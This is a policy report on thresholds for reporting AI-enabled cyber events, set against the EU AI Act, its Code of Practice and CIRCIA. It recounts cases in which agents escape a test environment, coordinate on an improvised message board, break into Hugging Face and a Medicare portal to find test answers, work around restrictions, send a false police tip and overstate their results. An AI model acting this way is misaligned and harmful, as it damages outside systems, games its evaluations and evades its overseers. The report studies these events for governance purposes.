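# Where the threshold for a reportable AI-enabled cyber event should sit

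## Five events and the terms needed to classify them

An AI-enabled cyber event is one in which an AI model carries out, assists or proves capable of an attack on computer systems, whether or not anyone is harmed. The term covers both a spy using a commercial model to break into a bank and a test result showing that a model could break into one if asked. Labs, the companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), often have evidence of such events that nobody else has, because their logs record the model's actions. The lab then has to decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell, and how soon.

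OpenAI faced that decision in the summer of 2026 over a German wiki. Satter reported for Reuters on 5 September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools, over many steps and with little supervision) had hijacked the wiki earlier in the year and used it as a base for cheating on tests. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The agents were acting on someone else's system without permission, though no one would class a wiki as critical infrastructure. Whether OpenAI owed anyone a report depends on how a reportable event is defined.

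A reporting threshold separates events that must be reported from those that need not be. The European Union's AI Act sets one, as does CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure operators. So do California's and New York's statutes on frontier AI, the guidance the US federal government issued in October 2026, and the labs' own policies. The CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, also has a threshold, but it works on a different principle. The thresholds differ widely across these sources.

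### The parts of a reporting rule

Any reporting rule has to specify who reports, what triggers the duty, how long the reporter has, who receives the report, and what protection the reporter gets in return.

Who must report an AI-enabled cyber event matters because the parties involved know different things, and a rule that binds only one of them will collect only what that party knows. A victim sees an intruder on its network but can seldom tell which model, if any, is driving the intrusion. The lab can read each step its model took but may not know whose machine was affected or how much damage was done. The business that deployed the model and the maker of the flawed software may also have relevant information.

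The trigger is what creates the duty to report. It can be harm, unauthorised access or a test result. Some triggers, such as a death, are matters of fact. Others require judgement, as when a rule covers only "serious" or "substantial" effects, and the company that would have to report usually makes that judgement.

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length, though people tend to argue about the length. A 72-hour deadline may shift by months depending on whether it runs from the intrusion, the first alert, or the day an investigator confirms what happened. Companies rarely discover an incident all at once. One team may notice something odd, another may close the ticket, and a third may work out months later what it meant.

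A report may go to a regulator, a national cyber agency, the software vendor, the victim or the public. A vendor can fix a flaw, a victim can check its logs, and a regulator can compare reports from different companies. A report to one does not inform the others, and even a report to the right organisation can reach the wrong people there.

Protection is the part of a reporting rule that drafters most easily neglect. A lab that reports its model entered someone else's computer is documenting conduct that might be criminal if an employee had done it deliberately. A safe harbour shields those who report from some legal consequences of what they report. Without one, a company's lawyers have good reason to read the reporting trigger narrowly and start the deadline clock late.

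### From capability finding to harm

Events can be placed along a line that runs from knowledge about a model to injury in the world.

The first event is a capability finding, which is evidence, usually from testing, that a model can do something dangerous. It involves no victim. A capability finding concerns the model, whereas a vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker could exploit, whether or not a person or model has found it. The two are often discovered together. A lab generally learns that its model can find flaws in a web browser by examining flaws the model has already found in one, and different people need to know about the capability and the flaws.

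A near miss is an event that could have caused harm or a reportable incident but did not. Unlike a test score, it involves something that actually happened, such as an agent trying to get past an access control and failing, or getting past it and stopping. Unauthorised access means that someone or something has entered a system, or reached data, without the owner's permission. Harm, the last category, covers stolen records, stopped services, financial loss and physical injury. In ordinary speech, "incident" starts at unauthorised access, and this report uses the word that way except where a statute defines it more narrowly.

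If the threshold sits early on this line, a lab can still hold back a model or a vendor can still patch a flaw, but most of what gets reported will never lead to harm. A regulator who waits for harm will receive few reports, nearly all of them about something that matters, but each will come too late to help the victim in that case.

Real events are also harder to classify than the definitions suggest. If a model takes over a server belonging to the lab that is testing it, the access is unauthorised, but the only victim is the company that would report it. A single run can produce a near miss at one organisation and an intrusion at another. Whether an event counts as a near miss also depends on the rule, because an event that falls short of a harm trigger may be well past an access trigger.

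### The espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against roughly thirty organisations around the world, which Anthropic did not name, and had got into a small number of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

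Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Over the ten days after detection, the company mapped the operation, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic did.

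This is the most conventional of the five events. Human attackers chose the targets and wanted the data, and the victims suffered real intrusions of a kind that cyber law has dealt with for decades. Anthropic's position was unusual because it supplied the tool but was neither attacker nor victim, and it could see the intrusions as one operation when each target would have seen only a separate break-in.

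Anthropic's view had limits, though. It found that Claude had often overstated its results to the people directing it, sometimes presenting credentials that did not work or "secrets" that were already public. A lab reading logs of such claims could easily overcount the damage. If a rule depends on the harm done to victims, the model's supplier will often need their help to know whether it has anything to report.

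### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week in part of its production infrastructure. An autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and had reported the matter to law enforcement. It was still checking whether the intruder had touched customers' or partners' data, and did not know whose model the attack had used.

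Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been running an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that restrain its commercial products. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

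OpenAI published a fuller history on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report. It begins on 12 May, two months before the intrusion, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages. Over the following weeks, such notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions, and at about that time an internal team saw some of this happening. On 26 June, agents gained administrator-level control of the package server.

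OpenAI's response bears directly on when a reporting clock should start. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to the technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. On 5 July the security team opened an incident and found signs of a full administrator-level compromise. On 6 July OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the server software. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

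The intrusion into Hugging Face proper ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents executed code on 41 of the company's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository and proposed a code change that never reached production. One agent copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one.

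OpenAI still knew nothing about this. On 17 July, after reading the public notice, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems prompted the investigation that revealed what had happened. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, the two companies compared evidence, found the same credentials and staging account in both investigations, and realised that they were investigating the same event.

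Other parties were affected less severely. OpenAI said on 28 July that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the episode, and had made no changes in two of them. They had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, but had not compromised the platform itself. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

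How quickly OpenAI reported depends on the starting date. On 20 July, it had evidence that its models had hit an outside company. It told the victim the same day and the public the next, which would meet almost any reporting deadline. But staff had first seen agents on the internet where they should not have been in late May, eight weeks earlier. The alert of 27 June and the incident of 5 July are also defensible starting points. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. All of this could have happened without bad faith. A rule that sets a deadline from "discovery" needs to define whose discovery counts and what they must have discovered.

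This event is also hard to assign to a single stage. Up to early July it could be called a near miss, since the damage seemed confined to OpenAI's own systems. According to the technical report, however, agents in an unrelated piece of research had used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform on 26 May. This did little or no visible damage, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected with the July intrusion. But if unauthorised access were the trigger for reporting, the threshold would have been met six weeks before that intrusion.

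The early public accounts were incomplete too. On 16 July the victim could not name the attacker's model, and OpenAI called its 21 July statement preliminary. The count of servers and repositories came in late August. If either company had waited until it could describe the event fully, other organisations would have gone five or six weeks without a warning. In the next case, a lab chose to wait.

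### The Medicare statistics portal

On 28 July OpenAI said its review had so far found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face compromise, though it had found a few accounts that models had entered during other evaluations. The review had not yet found what one of OpenAI's agents had done in Australia in June.

The best record of that event is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, on 18 June American time (early morning on 19 June in Canberra), it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, which administers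 the country's public health insurance.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's account that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's cautious statement that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts four Australian government systems that the model reached, more than the headlines suggested.

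OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, four weeks later and twelve weeks after the access. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report. The company now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

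The message moved slowly after it was sent. At 2.42 am, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public, describing the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They began checking the vulnerability after the weekend, confirmed it was real on 15 September, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

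The label probably caused some of that delay. An email about a vulnerability prompts the recipient to check whether a flaw exists and then fix it, and according to Information Age's timeline, the agency's staff did this. An email headed "our system broke into yours in June" would have prompted different questions and probably a telephone call. Both descriptions were accurate, since the portal had a vulnerability and an AI agent had used it to obtain files without permission.

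Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 23 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. It told Australians that this was "a new kind of cyber incident", a phrase that also appears in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The model was again an internal one without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The government has set up a taskforce and a rapid review and is preparing legislation.

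On the known facts, the harm was slight. The Australian government was angry about the delay in being told, which was the same length whatever the files contained. This makes the choice of trigger harder, because a rule that covers only serious harm would exclude this event, even though the government plainly thought it should have been told.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of event on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody at the company had intended, and some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The models had submitted visa applications and sent a tip to the police in Philadelphia.

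In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects leads on unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the incidents' overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

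The false tip is debatable as a cyber event. Anyone can fill in a tip form, so sending a false tip does not require breaking into anything, and a definition based on unauthorised access might exclude the case. Yet in most of the cases that Anthropic reviewed, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The same behaviour, in a more skilled and persistent model, led to the breach of Hugging Face's servers. The model's actions in the tip case could also have done more harm if the tip had happened to look more plausible. A detective might have spent days on it, or a family might have heard that there was a new lead.

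So the case only just fits these terms. It had almost no outside effect, its method was unremarkable, and the main reason to report it is what it reveals about the model and the controls around it. The police wanted to know about it simply because someone had put false information into a murder inquiry.

### Claude Mythos, and the dates of the other four events

In the fifth event, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos before releasing it and found that the model could discover serious software vulnerabilities. The event involved no intruder or victim.

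Later sections apply each definition to these five events. For the four in which a model acted on other people's systems, the reporting clocks would start on the following dates.

| Event | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign run with Claude | Detected while under way, September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic notified organisations during its ten-day investigation | 13 November 2025 |
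| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face detected it in the week of 13 July and learned the source on 20 July | 16 July (intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | 23 September 2026 |
| False police tip | July 2026 | After a delay that police put at two months, including the time taken to report | After the same delay | 9 October 2026 |

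## The EU AI Act: a serious incident requires harm

OpenAI did report the German wiki incident to one regulator. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report, which the EU's AI Act requires for the gravest AI failures. Neither has disclosed when the report arrived or which article required it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that any article did. The Act makes an event reportable when it has consequences such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The episode killed no one and stopped no critical infrastructure, and agents posting messages on a dormant wiki hardly amounts to serious harm to property.

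### What Article 3(49) covers

Under Article 3(49), a malfunction of an AI system, or an incident involving one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four results:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
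- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment

The opening words are broad. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, and the Commission's draft guidance, as summarised in Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, includes misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. An agent entering someone else's server without being instructed to easily counts as an incident. The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm with intermediate causes. If a model misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the reading, the patient's death can still count.

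"Leads to" narrows the definition, because the harm must have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) classes the definition as one based on realised harm, which excludes near misses. The paper compares it with the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI work the Commission wants to follow where it can. The OECD counts any disruption of critical infrastructure, while the Act counts only disruption that is serious and irreversible. An attack that shut down a hospital's systems for a week might therefore fall outside (b) if the hospital then restored everything from backups.

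The list does not include unauthorised access, so a break-in qualifies only through its consequences. Data theft is most likely to qualify under (c), the only category without the word "serious". EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an intrusion that exposes patient records could involve a breach of the rules protecting that data. But someone must have broken those rules, and it is unclear whether that would be the hospital with weak security, the person who sent the agent, or the lab that built it. Stolen trade secrets might count as serious harm to property under (d), if data is property for this purpose.

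### Two duties to report

The EU AI Act uses the same definition for two separate duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, and that authority must notify the Commission immediately. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, policing or running a power grid, and those that act as a safety component in certain products.

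Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the frontier models, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training computation exceeded 10^25 floating point operations.

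The phrase "without undue delay" sets no number of days; the deadlines in days come from the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

| What the AI led to | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: models with systemic risk |
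|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

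These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system probably caused the incident or, if someone died, as soon as it suspects this. The deadline runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident. Under the Code, it runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be much later. For example, a lab may read about a break-in and learn only the following week that its own agents did it. Neither text specifies whose awareness counts inside a large company, the problem that OpenAI's July alerts exposed.

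Both regimes accept incomplete first reports. Under the Code, the initial report gives the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the lab's response, and any action the lab recommends to the authorities. The lab then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

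Under a recital in the Code, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this removes a reason for a lab to argue that an incident falls below the threshold, and that a narrow reading would have fit poorly with OpenAI's promise to disclose more. But the recital offers much less protection than a safe harbour. It does not stop the Commission from fining a lab for what the report reveals, and it has no bearing on a victim's lawsuit or on a prosecution outside the EU.

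### The dates, and the unfinished guidance

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, pushed back the rules on high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for one of them, the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights before using the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it can bind only providers of systems that the law classes as high-risk, and the Commission's proposal postponed that classification too. The reporting duty in Article 73 therefore probably won't cover any systems before December 2027.

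The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and consulted on it until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final text to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The draft would be of limited use to a frontier lab anyway because it covers only Article 73, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes.

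In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission asked respondents above all for examples of how the new duty would overlap with other reporting regimes. DLA Piper (2025) described many terms in the definition itself as vague or undefined, and reported broad criticism from companies about this. A company unsure what "serious" means can over-report or risk missing a required report, and would understandably prefer a clearer and narrower definition.

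Civil society groups have since pushed in the other direction, though more on enforcement than on wording. Uuk reports that the Future Society and two other groups, along with members of the European Parliament and researchers, asked EU leaders in November 2026 for full enforcement against frontier labs. They also want the EU to be able to check what labs declare about themselves. A regulator that cannot inspect a lab's logs will seldom discover an incident that the lab decided not to report.

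### Does an attack made with a model count?

Of the reporting deadlines in the two regimes, only the Code's five-day deadline mentions cyberattacks. It applies where the involvement of a signatory's model led to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and exfiltration means that someone, or the model itself, takes them out of secure storage. The whole phrase could refer only to breaches of the lab's own security, such as theft of the weights or an attack on the servers that hold them. On that reading, the deadline would not apply if a customer used the model in a cyberattack to steal from a bank.

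The wording favours the broader reading. The deadline depends on the model's involvement having led to the breach, directly or indirectly, wording that fits a model as the cause more naturally than as the target. The Code lists cyberattacks separately from exfiltration, and its glossary treats items after "including" as a required minimum. It also requires every signatory to assess cyber offence, the risk of a model enabling large and sophisticated attacks. Under a recital, signatories are to interpret the measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce such risks. It would be strange to require signatories to assess the risk of attacks by their models but exempt those attacks from reporting.

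So attacks made with a model are covered, but the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definition wherever the two conflict, and the Act has no category for cybersecurity breaches. On a strict reading, the five-day deadline only speeds up reports of breaches that also cause one of the four harms. A report of a hack that seriously damaged property would be due in five days instead of fifteen, but a hack that caused none of the four harms would not have to be reported.

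A broader reading treats a serious breach as a serious incident even if it has not caused harm. The drafters presumably included theft of model weights because they wanted to know about it before anyone used the stolen model to hurt people. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and a lab would have a reasonable argument for not reporting a theft. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered, which gives providers some leeway.

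### Where other EU rules take over

If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations (category (c)). The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. This is meant to spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but it also means that reports of the most physical harms may go to authorities whose main work is not AI.

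For cyber incidents the most likely alternative is NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on the security of networks in sectors such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing. Under NIS2 an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Operators must report an incident if it is significant, meaning that it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption to their services or financial loss to them, or considerable damage to other people. They send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification.

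The words "capable of causing" put the NIS2 threshold much earlier than the AI Act's. If an intruder takes control of a water company's network and then leaves, the company has to report it, because the intruder compromised the network and could have shut it down. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not occur. An intruder stopped at the company's login page would be an example. Operators may report near misses voluntarily without taking on extra obligations.

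But NIS2 places the reporting duty on the organisation that runs the network. That organisation may never learn which model was used in the attack, and the lab that does know has no duty under NIS2 to report an attack on someone else's network. The EU Cyber Resilience Act does not cover this case either, because it requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their own products.

### Capability findings go by another route

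A test result that harms nobody cannot be a serious incident. Labs instead send it to the AI Office in a Model Report, which the Code requires by the time they place a model on the EU market. The lab must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and supply all the evaluation results relevant to understanding them, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For cyber offence, those results would cover a model's ability to find vulnerabilities automatically and write code that exploits them. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, while the public gets a summary at most.

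A Model Report gives the AI Office more information than an incident report, and it is required even if no one has been harmed. But a lab owes the report only when it places the model on the market, so it can know for months that an internal model is dangerous without having to submit one. A signatory acting in good faith may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version explaining why it went ahead. The AI Office does get some advance notice, because labs must estimate when they expect to exceed the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months. A regulator would learn more from an actual finding that a model is dangerous than from these forecasts.

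The Code treats near misses, meaning serious incidents that could have happened but did not, in the same way. Hennis counts three places where they matter: when a lab identifies risks, when it reviews its safety framework, and when it updates a Model Report. Incident reports are a fourth, because they must include any patterns from monitoring that are probably connected with the incident, and these can include data on near misses. None of the four requires a lab to file a separate report on a near miss within a fixed number of days.

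Model Report updates come closest to a reporting requirement for incidents that cause no harm. A lab must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened, and the Code gives near misses as an example of such grounds. The lab should make the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and must send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office might therefore still learn of a break-in that caused none of the Act's four harms, but through a Model Report update several weeks later.

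### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told journalists on 11 September that it could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

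So far the AI Office has sent providers formal requests for information, the first of them on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it had sent requests to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission has also asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the labs have changed since. The Commission would not need to ask for the number of incidents if it had a complete set of incident reports.

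Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit.

Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test is also disputed (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A lab could argue that this exclusion covers an internal evaluation even if the model escapes. However, recital 115, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes the duty as arising when "the development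 or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article. The Code also extends the reporting commitment to a model's entire life, and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards.

### The five events under both duties

Article 73 covers none of the five, because a coding assistant, a research agent and a model under test are not high-risk systems as the Act defines them. Annex III lists some AI that police forces use, but the Philadelphia police received the false tip and were not using the model that sent it. Whether the five are reportable under the Act therefore depends on Article 55 and the Code.

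The espionage campaign run with Claude is the clearest case for the Code's five-day deadline. Claude did most of the work in attacks that succeeded against several organisations, and an initial report would have been due about halfway through Anthropic's ten-day investigation. Whether the Act alone would require a report is less certain. That depends on what the spies took, which the victims know better than Anthropic does, and on whether the theft harmed property or breached fundamental-rights obligations. The model's release date also matters, because the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

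*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office. If the intrusion counts as a serious breach, the Code's reporting period began on 20 July, when the two companies matched their evidence, and an initial report was due by 25 July. The testing exclusion matters here because the most active model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

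The report may have been due earlier. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had traced the activity on its package server to a test run and found signs that the server was fully compromised. If a model's takeover of its own lab's server counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due on 10 July, one day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. The AI Office would have had little chance to intervene in a day, and it had no enforcement powers yet, but having to write the report might have led someone at OpenAI to ask whether the tests should continue. The Act's own definition of a serious incident would not have required a report, because nobody outside the company had suffered any known harm at that point.

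The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal probably caused no serious incident. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal information, the portal kept running, and category (c) concerns obligations under EU law. The Australian location does not by itself rule out a duty to report, because Article 55, unlike Article 73, does not tie the report to the member state where the incident happened. On the broadest reading of "cyberattacks", OpenAI would have owed the AI Office a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to the Australians. But the breach would also have to be "serious", and the agent did so little that this one is a weak candidate and at most a near miss in the Code's sense.

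The false tip that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the police falls well short of a serious incident under the Act. The model did not break into any system, the tip went to spam, and a model this small may not carry systemic risk as the Act defines it. If the police had acted on the tip and detained an innocent person, category (c) or harm to health might have applied, even though the model's conduct would have been the same.

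Anthropic's discovery of what Claude Mythos could do was not a serious incident, because finding a vulnerability in a test harms no one. Under the Code, Anthropic did not have to send the AI Office a Model Report with the test results until it placed the model on the EU market.

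## CIRCIA: the victim reports, and only substantial effects count

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires the organisation that suffered the attack to report it, whereas the EU AI Act places the reporting duty on the company that built the model. Until Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, the government had largely relied on victims to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to major attacks such as those on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline. Reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must pass each one to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours and send anonymised warnings to other potential victims.

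The reporting duty is not yet in force. The statute, the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), leaves the start date and much of the detail to a rule that CISA must write. CISA's April 2024 proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), is the best guide to that rule. The final rule cannot change the points that Congress settled in the statute.

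### Who is a covered entity

CIRCIA applies to "covered entities". Under the proposal, these are organisations in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that either exceed the government's small-business limit for their industry or meet a sector-specific criterion. The sector criteria cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems serving more than 3,300 people and police forces serving at least 50,000 people, whatever their size as businesses.

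The sectors are broader than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests. The food and agriculture sector includes farms and restaurants, so a large restaurant chain would have to report. The commercial facilities sector includes office buildings and cinemas. CISA names law firms, think tanks and advertising agencies among the few kinds of organisation that generally fall outside every sector.

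CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 entities, which would file a total of 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, or about two reports for every three entities. It put the cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would bear $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. Industry's largest expense would be learning what the rule requires, ahead of keeping records and filing reports.

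CISA chose this breadth deliberately. It reasoned that Congress had limited the kinds of incident it could ask about, so it needed many organisations to report to collect enough data to spot trends.

### The four effects that make an incident substantial

A covered cyber incident is a substantial cyber incident that a covered entity experiences. To be substantial, an incident must lead to at least one of four effects.

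| Effect on the covered entity | Example that CISA thinks would probably count |
|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or network | An intruder keeps access to the entity's systems over time |
| Serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations | An attack makes a release of hazardous chemicals noticeably more likely |
| Disruption of the ability to do business or deliver goods or services | Ransomware locks a company out of its industrial control system |
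| Unauthorised access through a compromised cloud or other service provider, or through the supply chain | An intruder gets in with credentials taken from the company that manages the entity's network |

The first effect will matter most for intrusions by AI agents. Whether a loss is substantial depends on the type and volume of data, the consequences and the loss's duration. Even brief access can qualify if the intruder reaches something valuable, such as administrator-level credentials. If an intruder exploits a known flaw but is caught and removed before doing much else, the incident would probably not be substantial.

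Only the fourth effect makes unauthorised access reportable by itself, and it depends on how the intruder got in. If an agent compromises a bank's cloud provider and uses it to enter the bank's systems, the bank must report even if the agent takes nothing. If the same agent enters through a flaw in software the bank wrote, the bank reports only if one of the other three effects follows. CISA reasons that a compromised supplier can expose thousands of customers at once, so even a minor intrusion at one of them may be part of a much larger incident.

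None of the four effects requires a human attacker or intent to cause harm. The underlying definition covers any occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" a system or the information on it. An AI agent that gets into a hospital's network while looking for test answers can therefore cause a covered cyber incident.

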